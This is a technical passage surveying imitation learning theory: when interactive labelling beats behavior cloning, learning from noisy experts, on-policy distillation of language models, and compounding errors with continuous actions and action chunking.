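The class must also be small enough that log|Π| doesn't grow much with T. Infinite classes need a different measure of size. In one simple class, each policy has d adjustable parameters and computes each action's probability from a weighted sum of features. The number of recordings needed is then proportional to d and grows only logarithmically with T. For richer classes, it may grow as a power of T, and Foster and colleagues leave the best possible rate open.

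Other knowledge about the expert can't always replace a small policy class. Viano and colleagues describe two-step tasks in which learning from recordings alone takes a number of runs proportional to the number of states, even though the learner knows that one of just two functions gives the expert's expected future reward. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) makes an assumption about the structure of the environment instead of requiring that a known class contain the expert.

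Training has to succeed as well. With deterministic policies, minimising the 0–1 loss gives the same rate as log loss if the learner matches every recorded action. But if optimisation leaves an average error of ε_opt per step, the shortfall can reach order RTε_opt. Foster and colleagues show that an excess log loss of ε_opt adds only order Rε_opt, which they count as an advantage. However, ε_opt is a total over the whole run for log loss and an average per step for 0–1 loss. An excess log loss of 0.001 at each of 100 steps gives an ε_opt of 0.1, so much of the apparent advantage comes from the units. The practical advantages of log loss are that it is easier to minimise and that it handles stochastic experts.

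*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives separate lower bounds for continuous actions such as steering angles, because two deterministic drivers may almost never choose exactly the same angle.

Finally, the recordings must show the expert whose performance the learner is supposed to match. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept the 2024 result for clean recordings but study recordings in which random wrong actions replace some of the expert's choices. Once the noise rate exceeds about 1/T, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with T, even if the learner knows the noise rate and the distribution of the wrong actions. At a noise rate of 10%, only about one 100-step recording in 38,000 is free of replaced actions.

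## When does it still pay to question the expert on the learner's own states?

Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can guarantee faster learning than behavior cloning on every problem. Their result measures data in whole runs, and it assumes that the policy class contains the expert and that the expert's actions are the right ones to copy. Later work finds that interaction can help when one of these conditions changes, or when the task has structure that a worst-case analysis ignores.

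### Paying by the label

In the fog example behind that result, one label from a foggy run is enough to determine which headlights to use. Labels for the other 99 steps add nothing, but counting runs doesn't measure this waste.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER (State-wise DAgger), asks for one label per run:

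1. Give every policy in the class Π the same weight.
2. Let the current mixture drive, drawing a policy according to the weights at every step.
3. Pick one state of the run at random and ask the expert for the right action there.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by the probability that it gave to the expert's action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds.
6. Draw one of the N mixtures at random and use it for a whole run.

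For a deterministic expert in the class, with u as the recoverability constant, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uT · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/N.

The log|Π| bound comes from tracking the total weight when each policy starts with weight 1/|Π| and the weights aren't rescaled between rounds. The total starts at 1, and step 4 multiplies it each round by the probability that the mixture gave to the expert's action. The expert's policy always gives that action probability 1, so its weight stays at 1/|Π| and the total can't fall below that. The product of the N probabilities is therefore at least 1/|Π|, so the summed log loss is at most log|Π| however long training lasts.

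A standard conversion from sampled to expected losses adds 2 log(1/δ). The result bounds the sum of the N mixtures' disagreement rates on their own states. Dividing by N gives the average rate, and the performance difference argument multiplies it by uT.

Suppose one interactive label takes C times as much effort as recording one state with its action. Li and Zhang take C to be at least 1, since labelling the learner's states is usually more work than driving. N interactive labels then take as much effort as CN/T recorded runs. With that many runs, cloning guarantees a shortfall of order RT log|Π|/(CN), where R is the reward range. STAGGER's guarantee is of order uT log|Π|/N, so it is better when C is well below R/u. For R = 1,000 and u = 5, this threshold is 200, ignoring constants.

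Including the constants lowers the threshold slightly. Suppose T and R are both 1,000, u is 5, the class has a million deterministic policies, and the engineer wants a shortfall of at most 10 with 95% confidence. STAGGER then needs about 9,900 labels, while cloning needs about 1,700 recorded runs, which contain 1.7 million labelled states, or 170 times as many.

STAGGER also needs 9,900 runs with the learner driving. The comparison doesn't count these runs, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a public road.

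The advantage shrinks when R is small. For the delivery robot, R is 1, and if a single wrong action can lose the parcel, u is also 1. The threshold is then 1, so STAGGER's guarantee is no better at any realistic price.

The comparison is between two upper bounds, and a method may do better than its bound. In the fog task, though, STAGGER does need fewer labels than cloning. Every method needs on the order of T/Δ runs to reduce the shortfall to Δ, but STAGGER labels only one state per run, while cloning records all T. Li and Zhang leave open how few labels suffice in general.

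Experiments compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated locomotion tasks (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D). Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the experts were trained networks. At equal cost per label, STAGGER performed better and was more stable than cloning. On several tasks it matched or surpassed cloning with half as many labels, and on Walker2D it still seemed worthwhile at C = 3. The gains on Ant and Hopper were smaller. These savings are far smaller than a factor of 200, but the theorem covers the worst case with discrete actions, while these tasks have continuous actions and cloning already does well on them.

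### Starting from recordings

Many projects already have recordings of the expert before the expert answers any questions. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every policy that contradicts a recorded action and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Up to a constant, its guarantee is the better of the bound for cloning from the recordings and the bound for STAGGER on the reduced class. The cloning bound can multiply log|Π| by as much as T, because the learner draws a new policy at every step and the proof must count all combinations of policies across steps. Li and Zhang conjecture that this factor is unnecessary.

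Combining the two sources can also be much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang construct a task in which an expert drives along a cliff edge and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the edge sends the car over the cliff permanently. A wrong action on the slope sends it to a rest area, from which only the expert's action leads back to the road.

- Cloning never learns how to leave the rest area, because the expert never goes there. It has to learn the right action in most of the slope's many states to avoid getting stuck.
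- STAGGER begins with policies that fall off the edge almost immediately, so it sees few edge states per run and learns slowly.
- WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from recordings and then needs a single answer in the rest area.

In a task with S states and horizon T, cloning can still fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to T after on the order of S recorded runs. STAGGER can also fall short by an amount proportional to T after on the order of TS labels. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about S/T runs, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of labels.

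In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps, cloning performed poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER was clearly more efficient than both baselines when it started with 800 recorded states, but when it started with only 200, it still had to explore the edge first.

In the experiments on four simulated bodies, between an eighth and a half of the labelling budget went to recordings. When recorded and interactive labels cost the same, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When interactive labels cost twice as much, a suitable mix of the two did better than either alone.

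### When correcting is easier than copying

Foster and colleagues also looked for tasks where interaction helps even when one counts runs. They describe three constructions and call them somewhat contrived.

In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule and its second is simple. The expert is like a driver at a toll plaza who picks a lane for obscure reasons and then turns back onto the motorway. Recordings of the expert show how to rejoin the motorway only from the lanes it chose, so a learner that relies on them has to copy the choice of lane. With DAgger, the learner can take any lane, ask the expert what to do next, and learn the turn.

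In the construction, cloning needs a number of recordings proportional to log|Π|, while DAgger matches the expert exactly after a number of runs that depends only on the required confidence. The lower bound applies to learners that must output a policy from the class Π.

In another construction, the expert again acts in a complicated random way, but the values of the actions are easy to learn. AggreVaTe, which trains on the expert's cost-to-go, succeeds after a few runs. DAgger needs a number of runs proportional to log|Π|, and so does cloning, even if each recorded state comes with the values of all the actions. AggreVaTe's original analysis did not show a strict advantage of this kind.

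The remaining construction adds one state to the fog task, like a tunnel full of artificial fog where asking the expert a single question reveals which headlights it prefers. The expert never enters the tunnel, so no recording shows it, and DAgger doesn't enter it either. An algorithm that deliberately enters it can identify the expert almost at once, while cloning and DAgger both still have a shortfall of order T/n after n runs. Interaction alone is not enough here, because the learner must also choose where to go.

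Viano and colleagues turned the first two ideas into a more general result. Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), needs a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's true value function (its cost-to-go expressed in rewards), rather than a policy class that contains the expert. The learner observes only the expert's actions, never rewards or values.

OVI trains one time step at a time, like forward training. At each step it collects states by running the policies it has already learned, and the expert labels them. Two players then compete. One picks the candidate value function that rates the expert's actions above the learner's by the widest margin. The other shifts the learner's probabilities towards actions that this function rates highly. If no candidate shows a large gap at the end, the true value function doesn't either, and the performance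 difference argument limits how far the learner falls short of the expert.

The number of questions needed for a shortfall of Δ is of order T⁵R⁴ log|𝒬|/Δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A variant reduces this to T³R² log|𝒬|/Δ² but doesn't reduce the amount of driving in the same way. Both bounds grow steeply with T, so OVI's advantage lies in the size of the class, not the horizon. The two-step tasks from the same paper show that recordings alone can't provide this advantage in general.

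The researchers also compared the methods on four simulated control tasks. The expert was a network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units. In a separate synthetic task, OVI reached the expert's reward much sooner than DAgger, although its runs never resembled the expert's.

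### When the expert sometimes errs

An expert's actions may also contain mistakes that nobody wants to copy. Sriraman and colleagues model this with a clean expert π* and a noise rule ν. At each step the available expert follows

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην,

so with probability η its action comes from the noise rule. The learner sees only this noisy expert but should perform as well as the clean one.

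The main difference between recordings and interaction is whether the expert's errors affect where the car goes. In a recorded run, one wrong turn changes all the later states, so the rest of the recording may show roads that a good driver would never take. When the learner drives and the expert only answers questions, a wrong answer makes one label wrong but doesn't change the car's path.

If the learner knows η and ν, it can look for a policy whose noisy version matches the noisy expert. The theorems bound how much any remaining mismatch can grow when the noise is removed. For a deterministic clean expert, the squared Hellinger distance grows, up to a constant, by at most a factor of (1 − η)^(−T−2) with recordings of the expert and (1 − η)^(−2) with questions on the learner's own states.

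| Noise rate η | Recordings, T = 100 | Recordings, T = 200 | Learner's own states, any T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 32,000 | 1.11 |
| 0.10 | 46,000 | 1.7 billion | 1.23 |

In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows by roughly the factor in the table. Recordings could still be useful in tasks where a wrong action has little effect on later states.

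For interactive learning they give two algorithms. NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) keeps a weight for every policy, as STAGGER does, but asks for labels on the whole run. It raises the weight of policies whose noisy versions make the expert's answers likely. With known noise and any expert in the class, it brings the expected squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert down to ε after on the order of

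T² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds. No algorithm can do with fewer than order ηT/(ε²(1 − η)²), so at a fixed noise rate the gap between the bounds is a factor of T and a logarithm.

Knowing the noise exactly is unrealistic, and the second algorithm, NAILGUN, doesn't require it. It assumes that the clean expert is deterministic, that the noise rate is at most α, and that the noise rule gives no action a probability above ρ. In any state, the right action then has probability at least 1 − α, and each wrong action has probability at most αρ. If α(1 + ρ) < 1, the right action is always the most likely answer.

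NAILGUN therefore takes the most probable action under its mixture and needs on the order of log|Π|/(ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²) rounds, which doesn't depend on T. For α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the noise multiplies the number of rounds by only about 1.6. The assumption fails when the expert's mistakes are habitual, because the learner can't distinguish an expert who makes the same wrong turn 60% of the time by mistake from one who does so intentionally.

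### On-policy distillation

Language-model developers use DAgger's pattern in *on-policy distillation*, with a model in place of the human expert. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers is behaviour cloning. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so training covers the states that the student's own mistakes produce.

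The loss is different, however. DAgger trains the learner to predict the expert's action. With the log loss, this amounts to minimising the *forward KL divergence* in each state s that the learner visits,

KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ_a π*(a | s) log(π*(a | s)/π(a | s)).

On-policy distillation usually minimises the *reverse KL divergence*, KL(π ‖ π*), which swaps the two policies. A common implementation samples a token from the student and penalises it by log π(a | s) − log π*(a | s). The teacher only has to supply the probability it assigns to the student's token, not the best token. The usual method also updates the student on its latest answers, whereas DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far.

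The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose the teacher is a pilot who passes a tree on the left or the right with probability 0.4995 each and flies straight into it once in a thousand flights. The student can either always go left or choose among left, right and straight ahead with equal probability. Forward KL is infinite for the first policy and 0.40 for the second, so minimizing it yields a student that hits the tree a third of the time. Minimizing reverse KL yields the student that always goes left, since the values are 0.69 for the first policy and 1.67 for the second.

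Standard on-policy distillation samples the student's answers at random during training, but a deployed model often picks its most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Based on their analysis, Sriraman and colleagues also recommend decoding greedily during training, while still comparing the full next-token probabilities. In their experiments, they combine this rule with ordinary gradient descent and call the method NAIL.

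| Method | Who writes the training text | Loss in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Noisy teacher | Log loss on the teacher's tokens |
| OPD-F | Student, sampling | Forward KL |
| OPD-R | Student, sampling | Reverse KL |
| NAIL-F | Student, greedy | Forward KL |
| NAIL-R | Student, greedy | Reverse KL |

### Two tests with a noisy teacher

In the first test, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running sum. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest, as the theory for clean experts suggests. The researchers then made the teacher draw a random digit 20% of the time. After the first wrong sum, all the teacher's later digits were random. Both NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and both forms of standard distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions.

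This test is close to the theory's worst case. Only about 0.3% of recorded answers contain no error, and an early error makes the rest of the answer worthless. The same rule applies to the student's text, so a student that samples at random soon makes a mistake and gets random feedback from then on. The researchers call the noise model pessimistic.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of one billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The noise came from raising the teacher's *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. All the interactive methods did much better than cloning when the teacher ran at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 only NAIL-R learned anything useful, and the others stayed at zero.

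A student can learn from a teacher that scores zero because raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the same token remains the most likely in every state. NAIL-R uses these probabilities along sensible, greedily decoded answers, while cloning trains only on the nonsense that the teacher samples from them.

The clean half of this test doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because the student is much smaller than the teacher and probably can't represent it. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* separates the two factors by using reinforcement learning to train each teacher from the student's own starting model, so the student can represent it. On a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on recorded answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor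 training speed.

This finding is in some tension with the motivation for the noise model. Sriraman and colleagues cite reports that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when teacher and student share an architecture, and they propose noise as the explanation. The finding and this explanation could both be right if some teachers are much noisier than others, but neither paper measures how noisy teachers are in practice.

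### How much the teacher has to reveal

Reverse KL has its own weaknesses. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a student with several teachers, counting the student's starting model as another teacher when training keeps the student close to it. Minimising forward KL gives the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, while minimising reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1.

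Consider a question with two possible answers. If one teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 and three others have no idea and give it 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.62 and the normalized geometric mean is 0.85. Reverse KL, which produces the geometric mean, preserves more of the expert's knowledge in this case. But a single confident mistake can then almost eliminate the right answer. If one teacher gives the right answer 0.9 and a misleading one gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the normalized geometric mean is 0.03.

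Another problem comes from the states on which training compares candidate policies. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that DAgger-style training with the usual distillation losses can keep a bad policy when a nearly perfect one is available. In their two-step example with two policies, the bad policy often visits a state that the good policy would handle badly but would hardly ever reach. DAgger fails in the same way in the earlier fork example, where it keeps "always Right" because "always Left" would make mistakes in the old town.

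Their remedy is to give less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach. If π_t wrote the text and π is the candidate, the loss in each state gets the weight

min{1, P^π(ξ)/P^(π_t)(ξ)},

where P^π(ξ) is the probability that π produces the history ξ up to that state. The learner can calculate the ratio from the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's part cancels. In the fork example, "always Left" never enters the town, so its mistakes there get a weight of zero and training selects it. The full algorithm also caps the loss of each run, and Liu and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible rate under a condition that limits the contribution of rare, very bad runs.

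This guarantee requires the teacher to reveal its probabilities for every possible action. Many implementations request only the probability of the token the student chose, and Liu and colleagues show that interactive learning can then need far more runs. If the student never tries the teacher's favourite action, the teacher's answers may not reveal which action that is. Runs written by the teacher avoid this problem because they show which actions it prefers. Under a stronger condition, which limits how much more likely a run can be under any student than under the teacher, learning from the teacher's runs reaches a comparable rate even when the teacher reports only the probability of each action it took. The best rate therefore doesn't require questioning the teacher on the student's own runs, even for reverse KL, which measures error on those runs.

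## What do the guarantees leave open for a controller in use?

Suppose training ends with a guarantee of 0.5 expected mistakes per 100-step drive. Before putting the controller in a car, an engineer needs to know what that guarantee covers.

### What half a mistake per drive means

An average of 0.5 mistakes per drive may mean one mistake in every second drive, or 199 flawless drives and one with a mistake at all 100 steps. By Markov's inequality, the chance of k or more mistakes in a drive is at most 0.5/k, and the theorem gives no stronger limit. The 95% confidence in the finite-sample version doesn't tighten this limit, because it only accounts for the chance of unlucky training data. The engineer needs about 600 test drives to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that happens in one drive out of 200.

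The guarantee also applies only to the system that produced the training states. If it rains, the same policy leads the car to different states. Suppose that at each step the wet road leads to a different next state than the dry road with probability at most η. Comparing a car on each road, as in the proof of the quadratic bound, shows that rain adds at most ηT(T − 1)/2 mistakes. For η = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is about 5, ten times the original guarantee. The growth is quadratic again because, once the two cars reach different states, the training data needn't include any state that the car on the wet road reaches. A good driver would also brake earlier in the rain, so some of the expert's answers for the dry road are wrong for the wet one.

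Bounds of this kind compare the controller with the expert, however good or bad the expert is. If the human driver tailgates, a perfect imitator tailgates too, and its error relative to the driver is zero. The 2011 guarantee holds for at least one policy in the training sequence, but the engineer still has to identify which one.

Training itself may be dangerous. DAgger has to let unfinished policies drive, and Ross and colleagues warn that the first few may make many more mistakes than later ones. In the earlier four-round example, the best policy made 4 mistakes per run, but a car that drove one run in each round would have made 52 in total. The regret bound limits this total, but even one mistake could cause harm that can't be undone.

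A common precaution is human-gated DAgger, in which a person decides when the expert takes over. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a partly automated version on a simulated furniture-assembly task. They let the policy fail and marked the moment when the expert should have stepped in. They then reset the simulation to that moment, which would be impossible with a real car, and recorded the correction from there.

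### When exact agreement is impossible

The bounds for discrete actions rely on exact agreement with the expert, which almost never happens with continuous actions such as steering angles.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* illustrates the consequence with an expert whose action is an unknown function of a number between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, but its expected 0–1 loss is still 1. With a thousand samples, the steering angle is off by about 0.001, too little for a passenger to notice. Yet the T²ε theorem allows an extra cost of 10,000 on a 100-step drive whose total cost can't exceed 100. The Hellinger bound for cloning is also uninformative here, since the two policies may never produce the same run.

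DAgger can train on squared error, and the bound ε_N + γ_N on the on-policy loss still holds. But the step from that loss to the task cost fails, because an action with a squared error of only 0.0001 still has a 0–1 loss of 1.

We can repair this step by assuming that the cost-to-go changes gradually. Suppose that changing one action by δ changes the expert's cost-to-go by at most Lδ. If ε is the policy's mean squared error on its own states, the performance difference argument gives

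J(π) − J(π*) ≤ L · Σ_{t=1..T} E_{s∼d_π^t}[‖π(s) − π*(s)‖] ≤ LT√ε.

For L = 5, T = 100 and a typical error of 0.01, the extra cost is at most 5. The bound is linear in T, but it scales with the square root of the squared error, so halving the bound requires reducing the squared error to a quarter of its value. At a cliff edge L may be very large, because a tiny difference in angle determines whether the car goes over.

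Control theory supplies a condition that keeps L small. A system is *exponentially stable*, in the incremental sense used here, if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs satisfy

‖s_{t+1} − s'_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖s_1 − s'_1‖ + Σ_{k=1..t} Cρ^(t−k) ‖a_k − a'_k‖.

The effect of a different starting point or a single different action fades by a fixed proportion per step. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, turning the wheel 0.1 too far at one step shifts the later states by at most 0.5 in total.

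A system is *open-loop* stable if this holds for the system by itself, as it may for a robot arm whose motors have their own position controllers. It is *closed-loop* stable if this holds when the expert is in control and a_k is a disturbance added to the expert's action. For example, a car eventually leaves its lane if nobody steers, but a good driver brings it back after a gust of wind. Closed-loop stability has the same role here as a small recoverability constant u had for discrete actions. If the costs and the expert's responses also change gradually with the state, L is of order C/(1 − ρ), however long the run.

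### Small errors that grow exponentially

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that recordings of an expert may not be enough to train a good imitator, even when the system is stable both with and without the expert.

The theorem concerns *simple* imitators. These choose each action from the current state alone, their average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness they add is the same in every state. The paper constructs a family of smooth, deterministic, stable problems in which a learner with n recordings can reduce its error on the expert's states, summed over the run, to some small ε_n. But whatever method the learner uses, on at least one problem in the family its imitator has an extra cost of order 1.05^T · ε_n, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the imitator has to be. This also applies to inverse reinforcement learning and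 offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the cost function, unless they interact with the system.

If the system may be unstable without the expert, the factor becomes 2^T, and no imitator can avoid it. The construction behind this result needs a state with at least 43 dimensions when T = 100.

The table compares these factors with the worst case for discrete actions, where cloning multiplies the summed error by at most T. The table leaves out constants and the caps on cost.

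| Steps T | Discrete actions | Stable system, simple imitator | Unstable system, any imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 11 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 10^30 |
| 200 | 200 | 17,300 | 10^60 |

The stable system's factor doubles about every 14 steps, and the learner must halve its error each time to compensate, although at 50 steps this system looks better than the discrete one. In the unstable case, an error of one in a million grows to 1 after about 20 steps.

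### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart, shown here with one choice of the paper's parameter. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action adds a_x and a_y to their next values.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + a_x | −0.9x + 0.6y + a_x |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + a_y | 0.2y + a_y |
| Expert's a_x | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
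| Expert's a_y | 0.6x | 0 |

Each system's expert sets x to 0 and shrinks y to a fifth of its value at every step. The relevant recordings all start with x = 0, so x stays at 0 and the two systems produce identical data. These data show the learner that the expert plays a_x = −0.6y, but not how the expert responds when x is nonzero.

Near zero, a smooth imitator that fits these recordings chooses roughly a_x = kx − 0.6y for some number k. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + k in System 1 and by −0.9 + k in System 2. The first factor is smaller than 1 in size only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no k satisfies both conditions. With the best compromise, k = −0.25, x grows in size by 15% per step in either system, which makes an error in x about a thousand times larger after 50 steps.

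Applying no control would have been safe in System 1, because a rise in x pushes y down and the term 0.6y then pulls x back. The expert cancels that pull, and can do this safely because it also corrects x directly. The imitator copies the cancellation but not the direct correction of x.

The first small error in x comes from other recordings, which start in a distant region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The learner can fit that curve only to within about ε_n, and the misfit causes that error in x. Given the dynamics, the learner could choose a suitable k and avoid the problem.

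### Ways around the lower bound

For stable systems, the theorem covers only simple imitators, and the paper shows how other imitators can get around the construction used to prove it. For example, suppose the next value of a single coordinate x is either 1.2x + a or −1.2x + a, where a is the action, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between a = 1.2x and a = −1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two must be right. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the effect of its first action.

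A policy can also pick one of the two actions at random, with equal probability, at every step. After ten steps only one run in 1,024 still has an error, but in that run the error has grown 6,300-fold. The average cost stays moderate only because the cost of each run is capped, and a guarantee on expected cost would not reveal those rare runs at all.

The paper simulates several methods on the stable system from its proof. Ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly, and its error when controlling the system rose during training while its validation loss fell. A *diffusion policy*, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Its randomness can differ from state to state, so it isn't simple in the theorem's sense. Executing four or eight predicted actions at a time improved results further. Purely random actions did worse at first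 but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system's own stability stopped their errors from accumulating. This suggests that the test is contrived.

Better data can also help. If the expert's recordings spread smoothly over a region around its usual path, and the expert's closed loop is stable, ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error even if the system is unstable without a controller. In the two-system example, recordings with x away from 0 would reveal k.

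The learner could instead match the expert's derivatives, meaning how the expert's action changes as the state changes. *TaSIL* (2022) adds a penalty for differences in these derivatives to the imitation loss, and it improved both cloning and DAgger on simulated robots. The penalty can be used when the expert is a planner or a neural network, which can supply derivatives, but not when the expert is a human driver.

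Rounding the steering angle to a finite set of values makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that the error's effect grows only polynomially with T if the expert's runs are stable and a small change of state is unlikely to change the rounded action much. Ordinary continuity isn't enough. The paper also favours fixed bins over learned codes because bins limit the rounding error for every action, while a learned code may be accurate only on average over the expert's data.

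### Action chunking and disturbed demonstrations

In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions, and executes some or all of them without observing the state again. Robot engineers had been doing this for years before anyone had a convincing theory of why it works. It seems a strange way to control a robot, since the policy ignores feedback while it executes those actions.

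Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain the benefit of action chunking through open-loop stability. Between observations, the policy can't react wrongly to its own drift, and a stable system shrinks the drift by itself. As a simplified example, suppose each new observation can make a deviation ten times larger and the system keeps four-fifths of it per step. Over a chunk of 11 actions, the deviation shrinks to 0.8^11, or about 9%, of its size, which more than offsets the tenfold growth.

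If the chunks of actions are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's run, summed over the run, is provably at most a constant times the summed squared error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon T. Besides open-loop stability, the theorem requires the learned policy to be stable in the dynamics that it implicitly predicts. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action doesn't help.

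When the system isn't open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues change the data by adding random disturbances to the expert's executed actions in half of the runs, while recording the actions the expert intended. The disturbances push the system hardest in the directions where errors would grow fastest, so the data contain the most corrections in those directions. They leave the other half of the runs undisturbed because disturbed runs drift away from the expert's normal path, and using only disturbed runs would leave an error that more data can't remove.

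With a stable closed loop and smooth dynamics and policies, the deviation is then at most of order T times the summed error on the mixed data. Zhang and colleagues call this bound linear in T, but the error is already a sum over T steps, so an error of ε per step gives a bound of order T²ε. Their finer analysis removes the extra factor of T once the error is small enough, under mild conditions on its distribution.

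Their experiments follow the theory fairly closely. On a simulated tool-hanging task, where low-level controllers make the arm stable, executing slightly longer chunks raised success rates sharply. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that lacks this stability, chunking severely hurt performance. Adding noise of up to about 40% of the maximum action size on HalfCheetah improved cloning when the labels excluded the noise, but ruined it when they included it.

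Stability may not be the main reason chunking works in practice, according to two papers from August 2026. Zeng and colleagues point to the demonstrator's memory. A person may pause for a second before inserting a part, and a policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long it has been pausing. Executing a longer chunk gets it past the pause. When they replaced human demonstrators with scripted experts that needed no such memory, executing one action at a time became the best choice on all four simulated tasks.

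The exception was training on only 100 demonstrations, where chunks of four actions worked best even with the scripted expert. Zhang and colleagues also trained on 100 runs or fewer in their tool-hanging test, so the two sets of results may be compatible, and compounding errors may matter most when data are scarce. Giving the policy a longer history worked better than chunking. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that were given 12 to 20 images and acted in short chunks succeeded in 93.2% of runs, against 90.6% for the best policy given two images.

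Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, agree that chunking reduces compounding errors, but found that policies can often reduce them without it. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose each single action from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking or better. Where chunking still did better, they attribute part of its advantage to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns many relations between old observations and present actions. Such a policy, executed with a random delay at each step, matched chunking in all their settings.

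### Do interactive labels remove the difficulty?

In the two-system example, one expert label is enough to identify the system as soon as the learner drifts to x = 0.001 with y = 0. The expert's label there is −0.0014 for one system and +0.0009 for the other.

There is a more general argument, which Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, use in their analysis. In any state, the learner's action equals the expert's action plus the difference between the two. The learner's run is therefore an expert run with a disturbance at every step. If the expert's closed loop is exponentially stable, and s*_t is the state that the expert would have reached from the same start, then

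Σ_t ‖s_t − s*_t‖ ≤ C/(1 − ρ) · Σ_t ‖π(s_t) − π*(s_t)‖.

The differences on the right side are measured in the states the learner itself visits, which DAgger trains on and recordings of the expert don't cover. The bound has no exponential factor. With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and an average difference of 0.01 over 100 steps, the deviations add up to at most 5.

The on-policy error must still be made small, and instability can interfere with that. An early policy that destabilises the system may reach states of size 2^T, and the regret and sampling terms grow with the largest slopes and losses. Tu and colleagues give a simple example with two directions in which the state doubles at every step unless the controller cancels the growth. The expert cancels it in both. Each of the m training runs starts in the second direction with probability 1/m, so the chance that none does is about 37%, as in the fog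 example. Cloning may then leave that direction uncontrolled, with an expected imitation error of about 4 · 2^T/m. For 1,000 runs of 20 steps, that is about 4,200. DAgger has the same problem if its policies never leave the first direction.

Tu and colleagues respond by allowing only policies that keep the system stable. If the expert's closed loop is *contracting*, meaning that nearby runs converge exponentially, the number of runs needed for a total imitation error of ε is of order q/ε², where q is the number of policy parameters. This bound doesn't depend on the task length T, and it holds for both constrained cloning and CMILe, an interactive method related to SMILe. The guarantees get worse when runs converge more slowly. At one intermediate level of stability, cloning needs on the order of T³/ε⁴ runs and CMILe needs on the order of T^7.5/ε⁸.

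These upper limits give no reason to prefer interaction, though they don't show that it hurts. The experiments do favor interaction. On an adjustable ten-dimensional system, with 250 training runs for each method, cloning's error on the states its own controller reached was nearly three times DAgger's in the most stable setting and over 15 times in the least stable. Enforcing the stability condition requires a mathematical certificate that engineers rarely have. Tu and colleagues left the condition out when they trained a simulated walking robot, after finding in a simpler test that it mattered only when the expert was nearly unstable and there was little data.

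Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptive questioning is unnecessary for near-optimal imitation in their setting. Disturbed demonstrations did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, and on a simulated humanoid DAgger sometimes suffered because its poor early policies collected poor data. They leave open how much interaction adds beyond this. Their method also needs new demonstrations, so it doesn't help when only ordinary recordings are available.

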